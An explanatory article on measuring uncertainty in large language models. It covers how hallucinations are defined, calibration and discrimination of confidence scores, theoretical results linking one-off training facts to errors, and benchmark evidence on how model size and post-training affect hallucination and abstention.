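# Measuring uncertainty in large AI models to reduce hallucination

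## What hallucination, confidence and uncertainty mean in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers to factual questions are often right, but the wrong answers usually sound just as fluent and assured. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. One way to limit the damage is to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong, so that the system can add a warning to a doubtful answer, run a search or replace the answer with "I don't know". This work is called uncertainty quantification, and much of its vocabulary comes from statistics and weather forecasting.

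### How a model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* as an example. The model receives the question and a cue that an answer should follow, and it should give "Charles" a high probability. The software adds "Charles" to the text and runs the model again, and "Darwin" should now be the most probable token. The whole answer is built this way, one token at a time, and no step checks whether it is true.

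The probabilities start out as raw scores. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising the constant *e* to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The software then draws a token at random in those proportions, so it would pick "car" about one time in ten. Developers can concentrate or spread out the probabilities with a setting called the temperature, which divides the scores before the conversion. The probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.50 at a temperature of 2. At a very low temperature, a model asked the same question again gives almost the same answer word for word,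 but this consistency comes from the setting and isn't evidence that the answer is right.

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If "Charles" has a probability of 0.90, and "Darwin" after "Charles" has 0.99, then "Charles Darwin" has about 0.89. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this product as the natural counterpart of the confidence score in older classifiers. Its weakness is that it gives the probability that one particular string of words follows the question, not the probability that the claim is true. "Darwin", "Charles Darwin" and "It was Charles Darwin" all make the same claim, but the model splits probability among them.

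Training sets these probabilities in two phases. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text, and the training algorithm adjusts it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The network learns facts as well as grammar this way. For example, a network that learns to complete a sentence about the author of *A Room of One's Own* has learned something about Virginia Woolf. The result is a base model, which continues text whether or not the continuation is a helpful reply. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and then on judgements of which responses are better. Post-training shapes how the model answers, including how often it hedges or declines.

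### When a falsehood counts as a hallucination

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

The paper defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, where "plausible" excludes gibberish, which current models rarely produce. In older work on summarising documents, the term meant text that departs from its source. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) covers both senses. It distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with real-world facts, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the prompt, the supplied text or the model's own reasoning. Factual question answering mostly concerns factuality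 errors, which a grader can detect by checking the answer against a reference.

Sources disagree on whether a falsehood must also be confident to count as a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's announcement of Kalai's paper, includes both views. It first describes hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", then a few lines later defines them as plausible but false statements. A wrong answer that begins "I'm not certain, but I think" could be a hallucination under the second description but not the first.

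*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a response that includes a wrong answer is incorrect even if it expresses doubt about that answer. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a response that names him but adds, while admitting doubt, that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is marked incorrect. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a later Korean benchmark, keeps this rule.

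Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, take the opposite view, arguing that a wrong answer with an appropriate hedge is no longer a hallucination but "a hypothesis offered for consideration". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, agree, reasoning that a flat assertion does more harm because it gives the reader no cue to check it. They also reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported having done so in their own work. The sample is small, and people with views on definitions may have been more likely to reply. Still, because definitions vary,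 hallucination rates from different papers are often not comparable, and the same answers from the same model can have a high rate under one definition and a lower rate under another.

SimpleQA's strictness has some merit because the grader never has to judge how strong a hedge is, and a model cannot avoid the penalty by putting "I think" before every answer. Yona and colleagues concede that hedging every answer equally gives the reader no information. Still, the narrower definition of hallucination, a plausible falsehood stated confidently, suits the study of uncertainty better because it counts the missing warning as part of the error. It also leaves room for abstention, or declining to answer, as in "I don't know". Unlike a hedged answer, an abstention gives the reader no claim to use or check.

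### Confidence in an answer, uncertainty about a question

Confidence is a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a particular answer is to be correct. Uncertainty applies to the question, and describes how widely the model's probability is spread over all the answers it might give. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that confidence helps in accepting or ranking answers, while uncertainty helps in deciding whether to answer at all or to use a tool such as a search engine.

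Confidence and uncertainty are different measures, though papers often use the words interchangeably and low confidence does tend to go with high uncertainty. Suppose a model gives its best answer a probability of 50% on each of two questions. On the first question, one other answer has the remaining 50%. On the second, a hundred other answers share it equally. Confidence in the best answer is the same in both cases, but entropy, the usual measure of spread, is 1 bit for the first question and about 4.3 bits for the second. Liu and colleagues describe another mismatch, which is peculiar to systems that sample their answers. A model may put 95% of its probability on one answer, so that its uncertainty is low, and still randomly draw a different answer, in which its confidence is also low.

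A model's wording may not reflect either quantity. Yona and colleagues distinguish a model's intrinsic uncertainty, which is high when repeated attempts would give conflicting answers, from its linguistic uncertainty, the doubt its words express. DeepSeek-V3's answers to the birthday question show how the two can differ. The prompt asked for a bare date, but only if the model knew it, and the model gave a different date on each of three attempts without expressing doubt.

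Uncertainty can also be classified by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as that of a fair coin toss, lies in the question or the world, and no better model could remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or capacity could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares the coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but could look up the word in a dictionary. For a language model, the standard epistemic case is a birthday that no document in its training data lists. The date is fixed and somebody knows it, but a guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

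Both kinds of uncertainty can apply to the same object. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin that may or may not be biased. A thousand tosses would show whether it is biased, but the next toss would still be random.

The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less clear in language. Liu and colleagues class an ambiguous prompt, such as a request for the capital of "this country", as aleatoric because even a perfect model could not tell which country the user means. Yet asking the user would resolve the ambiguity. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out more generally that what counts as reducible depends on what new information one allows into the problem. The distinction still helps in deciding what to do next, because a search may find the birthday but won't help predict the coin toss.

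Kang and colleagues closely link hallucination to epistemic uncertainty: a model that has to answer when it lacks knowledge is more likely to fabricate. The line between the facts a model can recall and those it cannot is its knowledge boundary. Because a model may fail on one phrasing of a question and succeed on another, Kim and colleagues asked each question in 30 equivalent phrasings that added no hints. They found that about ten were enough for a fairly stable result. If the model answers any phrasing correctly, it can recall the fact. If it answers none correctly, it probably lacks the fact or cannot recall it, but another phrasing might have worked, so this method gives an upper limit on the number of facts the model cannot recall.

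### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two ways to judge the confidence scores a system attaches to its answers. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If calibration is perfect, 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

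Yona and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table compares it with two other hypothetical models that also get 60 of 100 questions right.

| Confidence scores | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every answer | Yes | 0.5 |
| 90% on the 60 correct answers, 80% on the 40 wrong ones | No | 1.0 |
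| 90% on 50 answers (45 correct), 30% on the other 50 (15 correct) | Yes | 0.81 |

With uniform scores of 60%, a user can only accept every answer, including 40 errors, or refuse every answer and lose 60 correct ones. The model with scores of 90% and 80% is badly overconfident, since none of its answers at 80% is right, but a cut-off at 85% would remove every error and keep every correct answer. Its scores are also easier to correct. Anyone with a sample of graded answers can relabel 90% as 100% and 80% as 0%, but relabelling a hundred identical scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

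### From weather forecasts to language models

Weather forecasters faced these problems long before computer scientists. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed grading probability forecasts by the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid defined calibration formally. As Kalai and colleagues summarise it, for every probability *t*, it should rain on about a fraction *t* of the days with that forecast. A forecaster in a town where it rains on 60% of days can pass Dawid's test by announcing 60% every morning, even though this doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

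In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed when a pattern-recognition system should abstain, or refuse to classify an input. Under Chow's rule, the system classifies only if the probability of the most likely class clears a threshold, which depends on how much worse an error is than a refusal. If an error is ten times as bad, the threshold is 90%. The rule assumes that the probabilities are right, but in 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that those of modern neural networks often were not. Deep image classifiers were more accurate than their small predecessors but also much more overconfident. Guo and colleagues removed much of this overconfidence by dividing the networks' raw scores by a single constant, fitted on held-out examples. This constant is called the temperature, and the same parameter controls randomness in text generation.

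Those classifiers chose from a fixed list of labels, so every input came with one ready-made set of probabilities. Kang and colleagues note that a language model instead produces a new distribution at every token and that its possible answers are practically unlimited. Hu and colleagues add that post-training can distort the token probabilities. Researchers therefore have to extract confidence in a generated answer, and they do so in more than one way. Wei and colleagues asked models to state a percentage, and separately asked the same question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer came up. Developers have been slower to publish such measurements. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 included calibration curves in 2023, but Hu and colleagues, writing in 2026, found no major model release since then that had explicitly evaluated calibration.

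Why do models' answers so rarely show when they are likely to be wrong? And how can anyone measure that likelihood using only the model's words, probabilities and internal workings?

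## Why training on text produces false statements

Training text contains factual errors, and a model that learns to imitate it will repeat some of them. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining pushes a model towards false statements even if every statement in its training text is true. The paper, published in *Nature*, develops the argument of the preprint that opened with the example of Kalai's birthday.

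The proof concerns models that learn the distribution of true text fairly well from a finite sample. Some other systems never state a falsehood. A program can answer every question with "I don't know" or recite true documents word for word, but neither approach gives realistic probabilities to unseen text, which is the goal of pretraining. A model that matched the distribution of true text perfectly would also make no false statements, but it would need an impractical amount of data.

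### From generating text to judging it

To write only true statements, a model must in effect separate true candidates from false ones. Kalai and colleagues formalize this as a classification task called Is-It-Valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set of valid texts, V, and a set of errors, E. Half of the items in the task are valid texts from the same source as the training data, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. A classifier has to label each item as valid or invalid.

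Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 relates its mistakes in this task to the share of its own output that is false:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is tiny when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of real text with a probability above the threshold and the same share for the model's own output.

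The factor of 2 comes from the classifier's two kinds of mistakes. The first is accepting a false text. False texts make up half the task and are equally likely, so each one accepted adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate. The classifier accepts a text only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so the same text adds more than twice as much to the model's rate of false output. The second mistake is rejecting valid text. Suppose 30% of real text falls below the threshold. Real text is half the task, so these rejections add 15 percentage points to the misclassification rate. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's own output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be false, which is about twice the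 15 points added to the misclassification rate.

The table applies the theorem to one question, a particular person's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Real text about this person always gives the right date.

| Hypothetical model | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
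| Always gives the right date | 0% | 0 | None | 0% |
| Always says "1 January", which is wrong | 50.1% | 1 | None | 100% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | None | 0% |

The model that spreads its probability evenly is calibrated but almost always wrong. The model that always abstains makes no errors, but it has the largest possible δ because its output looks nothing like real text.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. It minimises cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to real text. The model's output could be adjusted by multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by the same factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. If 40% of real text lies above the threshold but only 30% of the model's output does, raising the factor slightly above 1 lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss at a factor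 of 1 has exactly the size of δ. Once training has settled at a minimum, small adjustments of this kind can't lower the loss, so δ is close to zero. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, which is a modest assumption for a large network.

The argument does not depend on the network's design or on generating text one token at a time. Theorem 2, a version with prompts, has the same form.

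### Facts that appear only once

The theorem lets us explain hallucination by asking which texts are hard to classify. A model can easily tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" because spelling follows rules that it can learn from other words. It has trouble telling a stranger's correct birthday from a wrong one because birthdays follow no rule. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish such arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out without having seen them. They find no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

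For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The training text sometimes gives the answer, sometimes says "I don't know" and never gives a wrong one. A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. If eight of ten examples give Einstein's birthday and the other two give the birthdays of two other people, the singleton rate is 20%, even though two of the three people are singletons. Under Theorem 3, with a probability of at least 99%,

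error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, a billion training examples and a δ of zero, the bound is 18.9%. This is the basis for the paper's rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With only ten thousand examples, the term in N is 0.9 and the bound is useless.

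The singleton rate estimates the share of future examples that will concern facts missing from the training text. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a collector catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%, since each of those 20 would have been new if caught last. Likewise, if 20% of training examples are singletons, about 20% of future examples of the same kind will concern a birthday that the training text never gave.

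The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains why these gaps become errors. Training cannot depend on answers missing from the training text, so those answers can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. Any classifier fixed in advance then does no better on average than a coin toss on the unseen questions. Doubling that 50% misclassification rate, as in Theorem 1, gives an error rate of about 100% on those questions.

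A pretrained model could avoid these errors by outputting "I don't know", but that answer is rare in the text it imitates. Suppose writers who mention a birthday give the date 90% of the time and admit ignorance 10% of the time. A calibrated model will do the same, even for people whose birthdays are missing from its training text, and its dates for them will be guesses. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text therefore does not remove the problem. The supplement describes a simple calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer in its training text, abstains on other questions at the rate found in real text, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be made much stronger in this setting.

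Models rarely get country capitals wrong. Capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate for them. The facts at risk are those that appear only once, in documents such as obituaries and the minutes of town meetings. Kalai and Vempala add that developers remove duplicates from training text, and that in many natural distributions a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the sample.

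Some real facts are more predictable than the theorem assumes. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post about what somebody ate for lunch, where and why. Most such details are arbitrary, but some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model can learn the habit. They concede that real text, with several related facts in each document, might allow a lower error rate than their bound. Their definition of a fact is also narrow. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact in their framework is anything that the source of the training text could contain, so if a model trained on Wikipedia stated a truth that Wikipedia leaves out, that would count as a hallucination. The bound is best read as an explanation of which facts a model risks getting wrong. It can't predict a particular chatbot's error rate, partly because post-training changes δ.

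### Experiments on one-off facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link by controlling how often each fact appears in the training data. They call the share of facts seen once the monofact rate, following Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the bound. In one set of experiments, they trained bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film records at a time. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, and a film with its director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

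That is half the slope one might expect from the bound alone, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relation varied with model type and size, and they treat the theory as a guide to the direction of the effect.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with lower rates again made fewer false statements, and they also learned faster. To test the role of calibration, Miao and Kearns deliberately miscalibrated the smaller T5 model by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training, which concentrated probability on a few well-learned facts. The model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while its accuracy when prompted for a fact stayed about the same. Without the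 repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but the hallucination rate stayed higher.

In the GPT-2 models, however, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. Repeating facts may also make a model bring them up too often.

These experiments support the theory's main prediction, that one-off facts produce errors. But they are far from a test on a modern chatbot, because the models were small and Miao and Kearns used film records and synthetic biographies instead of ordinary web text. Kalai and Vempala also reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so a replication by a group with no connection to the theory would be valuable.

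### Errors that more facts would not fix

Some errors occur even though the training data contain everything the model needs. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably got it right. If the two models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, their results differ because of how they handle the task.

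The reduction to classification also implies that if no setting of a model's parameters would make it a good classifier, none will make it a reliable generator. The paper's example is the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" should continue with "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

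Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain. Authors want readers to find their work, so most titles appear on personal pages, in catalogues and in other papers' references. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet fabricated citations have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a network has to store titles alongside many other facts. Kalai and colleagues note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training text. If so, looking up references in a database would help even if it contained only titles from the training text.

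The preprint lists further causes. Some questions, such as a request to decrypt a coded message, require more computation than any system can perform. Others are unlike anything in the training data. For example, a model trained on many copies of the riddle about a pound of feathers may answer an unusual version incorrectly. A model can also repeat errors in its training data. These causes call for different remedies, and a high error rate does not by itself show that a model lacks facts.

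### Two meanings of calibration

The claim that calibrated models must hallucinate does not conflict with using calibrated confidence to reduce hallucination, because "calibrated" means something different in each case. Theorem 1 concerns the text a model generates, and a model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it produces with a given probability are, on average, equally common in real text. Calibrated confidence concerns the score attached to an answer.

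The model that gives all 365 dates equal probability is wrong 364 times out of 365 when it draws a date at random from its distribution. The same distribution gives the chance that the chosen date is right, which is 1 in 365. If the system reports this probability with its answer, its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If it uses the probability to withhold the answer, it makes no error. Its output is then no longer calibrated in the sense of Theorem 1, because it says "I don't know" where real text gives a date, but this does no harm to someone who wants true answers. The problem arises when the system samples a guess and presents it without the probability.

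OpenAI's curves for GPT-4 show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Both Kalai papers cite the curves in support of the theory. But as Kalai and Vempala acknowledge, the curves measure the model's confidence in the options on a multiple-choice test, not the calibration of freely generated text, which may differ.

Calibrated confidence doesn't prevent false answers either. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but a user who ignores the scores will believe falsehoods. The scores reduce hallucination only if the system or the user acts on them.

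### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala's result applies only to calibrated models, and they note that post-training already trades some calibration for fewer hallucinations. They reject the claim that their result proves hallucination can never be eliminated, though some readers have drawn that conclusion from it and from other papers.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim, and their proof uses diagonalisation. They number all possible questions and all the language models in some computable list, counting each stage of a model's training separately. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question, and a refinement of the proof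 makes each model wrong about infinitely many.

The proof is sound, but it uses a very strict definition of hallucination. A model hallucinates if it differs from the correct answers on even one input, and Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers specifically so that the models fail. The proof gives no estimate of how often a model errs on questions that people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar point in reply, as its title suggests. Xu and colleagues also identify some concrete tasks that are too long for current models, such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet, where adding one to *n* doubles the number of strings. They accept that the theorem does not cover models with access to outside knowledge such as a database, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

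*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that there is a trade-off between avoiding errors and covering everything that is true. In its setting, a learner sees examples from an unknown set of valid strings and must produce new ones. Suppose it has seen 2, 4 and 8, and the set could be either the powers of two or all the even numbers. It can safely continue with 16 and 32, which are valid in both cases. To cover every even number it must also produce 6, which is an error if the set is the powers of two. With only two possible sets, more examples would eventually be enough to identify the right one. But earlier work by Gold and Angluin showed that for many infinite collections of possible sets, no number of valid examples is enough.

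Kalavasis and colleagues show that for such collections, no system that generates text token by token can both avoid all errors and cover every valid string. A system can avoid errors if it gives up some coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) extends the analysis to learners that may err at a fixed rate, and finds that for every such rate, there are collections a learner can generate at that error rate but not at a lower one. The obstacle in the original theorem disappears if the learner also sees examples marked as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues think this suggests that post-training feedback on what not to write could be crucial.

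A system can also avoid hallucinating by abstaining. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It answers the questions these cover, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, so hallucination is inevitable only under further conditions, such as requiring the system to be calibrated or to answer every question. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), published the following month, cites the preprint but still claims inevitability in its title.

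The calculator and database are a valid counterexample, but they make a poor assistant because they leave almost every question unanswered. A useful system has to answer a wide range of questions and abstain only when it would probably be wrong, so it needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Pretraining does not teach a model to act on such an estimate, and many benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining. Training a larger model on more text would leave fewer gaps to fill with guesses, but that is not necessarily a simpler remedy.

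## What larger models change and what they leave unchanged

Developers scale up a language model by adding parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, and training it on more text with more computing power. Larger models usually answer more factual questions correctly. But in several evaluations in 2024 and 2025, newer or larger models also gave more wrong answers, or were no better at declining questions they could not answer. These results are the main evidence for the claim that scaling causes hallucination.

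### The evidence against scaling

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. The smallest had 350 million parameters, and several had about 175 billion. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and edited text. Zhou and colleagues used 15 phrasings for each kind of task and marked every response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

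Zhou and colleagues found that larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers. These models also avoided far fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers much more often. People asked to check the answers often missed errors, including on questions they considered difficult.

The models also did not become dependable on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions in any task, after adjusting for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. This makes errors hard to anticipate. Nobody used the earliest models for arithmetic, because they failed at 20 + 183, but someone who has seen a later model add 50-digit numbers has no reason to expect it to fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

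The paper's title attributes the problem to both size and instruction training, but the data partly separate the two and show that much of the lost caution came from post-training. Nine of the base models had a post-trained counterpart of the same size. The post-trained models were generally correct more often, but they avoided answering less often and gave more wrong answers overall. In the GPT family, the largest GPT-3 model of 2020 and its successors up to GPT-3.5 are all thought to have 175 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the differences between them.

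The "avoidant" category includes refusals and hedges, but also any other text that fails to answer. A base model that follows a question with another question counts as avoidant, although nothing suggests that it detected a gap in its knowledge. Such a response is safe in that nobody would mistake it for an answer, but part of the fall in avoidance shows only that later models had learned to respond to what the user asked. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in newer models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Because they picked these examples by hand, the collection shows that the problems persisted but not how common they were.

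In April 2025 OpenAI published a system card, or safety report, for o3 and o4-mini, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about public figures, o3 had an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for its predecessor, o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, which led to more correct claims and more false ones. The smaller o4-mini did worse than o3 on both measures, with 36% and 48%, and OpenAI noted that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The comparison between o3 and o4-mini is therefore evidence against larger size being the cause of o3's higher hallucination rate.

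*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models decline to answer when they should, using 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, including in mathematics and science, the fields that such training concentrates on. Reasoning models may detect that a question is unanswerable but fail to say so. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that they internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet still answer both.

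So the evidence from 2024 and 2025 mostly implicates post-training, including training for reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues' result supports the weaker claim that increasing a model's size does little to teach it when to abstain.

### Counting errors and gaps separately

A model can give fewer wrong answers by knowing more or by abstaining more often when it does not know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed a benchmark that helps to distinguish the two. Their November 2025 paper, *AA-Omniscience*, reports results for 36 models on 6,000 short questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities.

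An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard, so the error rates are much higher than a typical user would see. The models cannot search, and they are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

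One question requires the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The grader, another language model, marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. A reply counts as not attempted if it states that the model is not certain without checking a source. A reply that states that the model doesn't know and then suggests two possible answers also counts as not attempted, a more lenient rule than SimpleQA's.

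The benchmark has three main scores. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so it runs from −100 to 100. The third is the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Correct answers do not appear in this formula. The rate describes what the model does when it fails to give the right answer, and it is not the chance that a user will receive a wrong one. That chance depends on accuracy as well:

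share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

The table gives four results from November 2025. Jackson and colleagues reported the accuracy figures, three of the hallucination rates and the net score for Claude 4.1 Opus, and the other numbers follow from the formulas.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
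| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | About 0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | About −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | About −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku made the fewest errors of the four models, but its net score was still negative because it answered so few questions correctly. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a program would get by replying "I don't know" to every question.

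Jackson and colleagues could compare models by size only when developers had released the weights, which reveal the number of parameters. Among these models, accuracy clearly rose with size, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than some larger models. Llama 3.1 405B, which is very large but comparatively old, beat newer models that do better on general tests of ability.

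This result fits neither the claim that scaling causes hallucination nor the hope that scaling cures it. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the models differ in training text and post-training as well as in size. Either of those other differences could hide an effect of size on the hallucination rate. A cleaner test would apply the same training procedure to models of several sizes.

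### More knowledge, but little more restraint

Scores rose a great deal over the following year. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score on the revised benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), as of early December 2026. At its highest effort setting, it answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67.

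These two numbers are enough to work out the hallucination rate. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It failed to give the right answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is about 57% (12 divided by 21). Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

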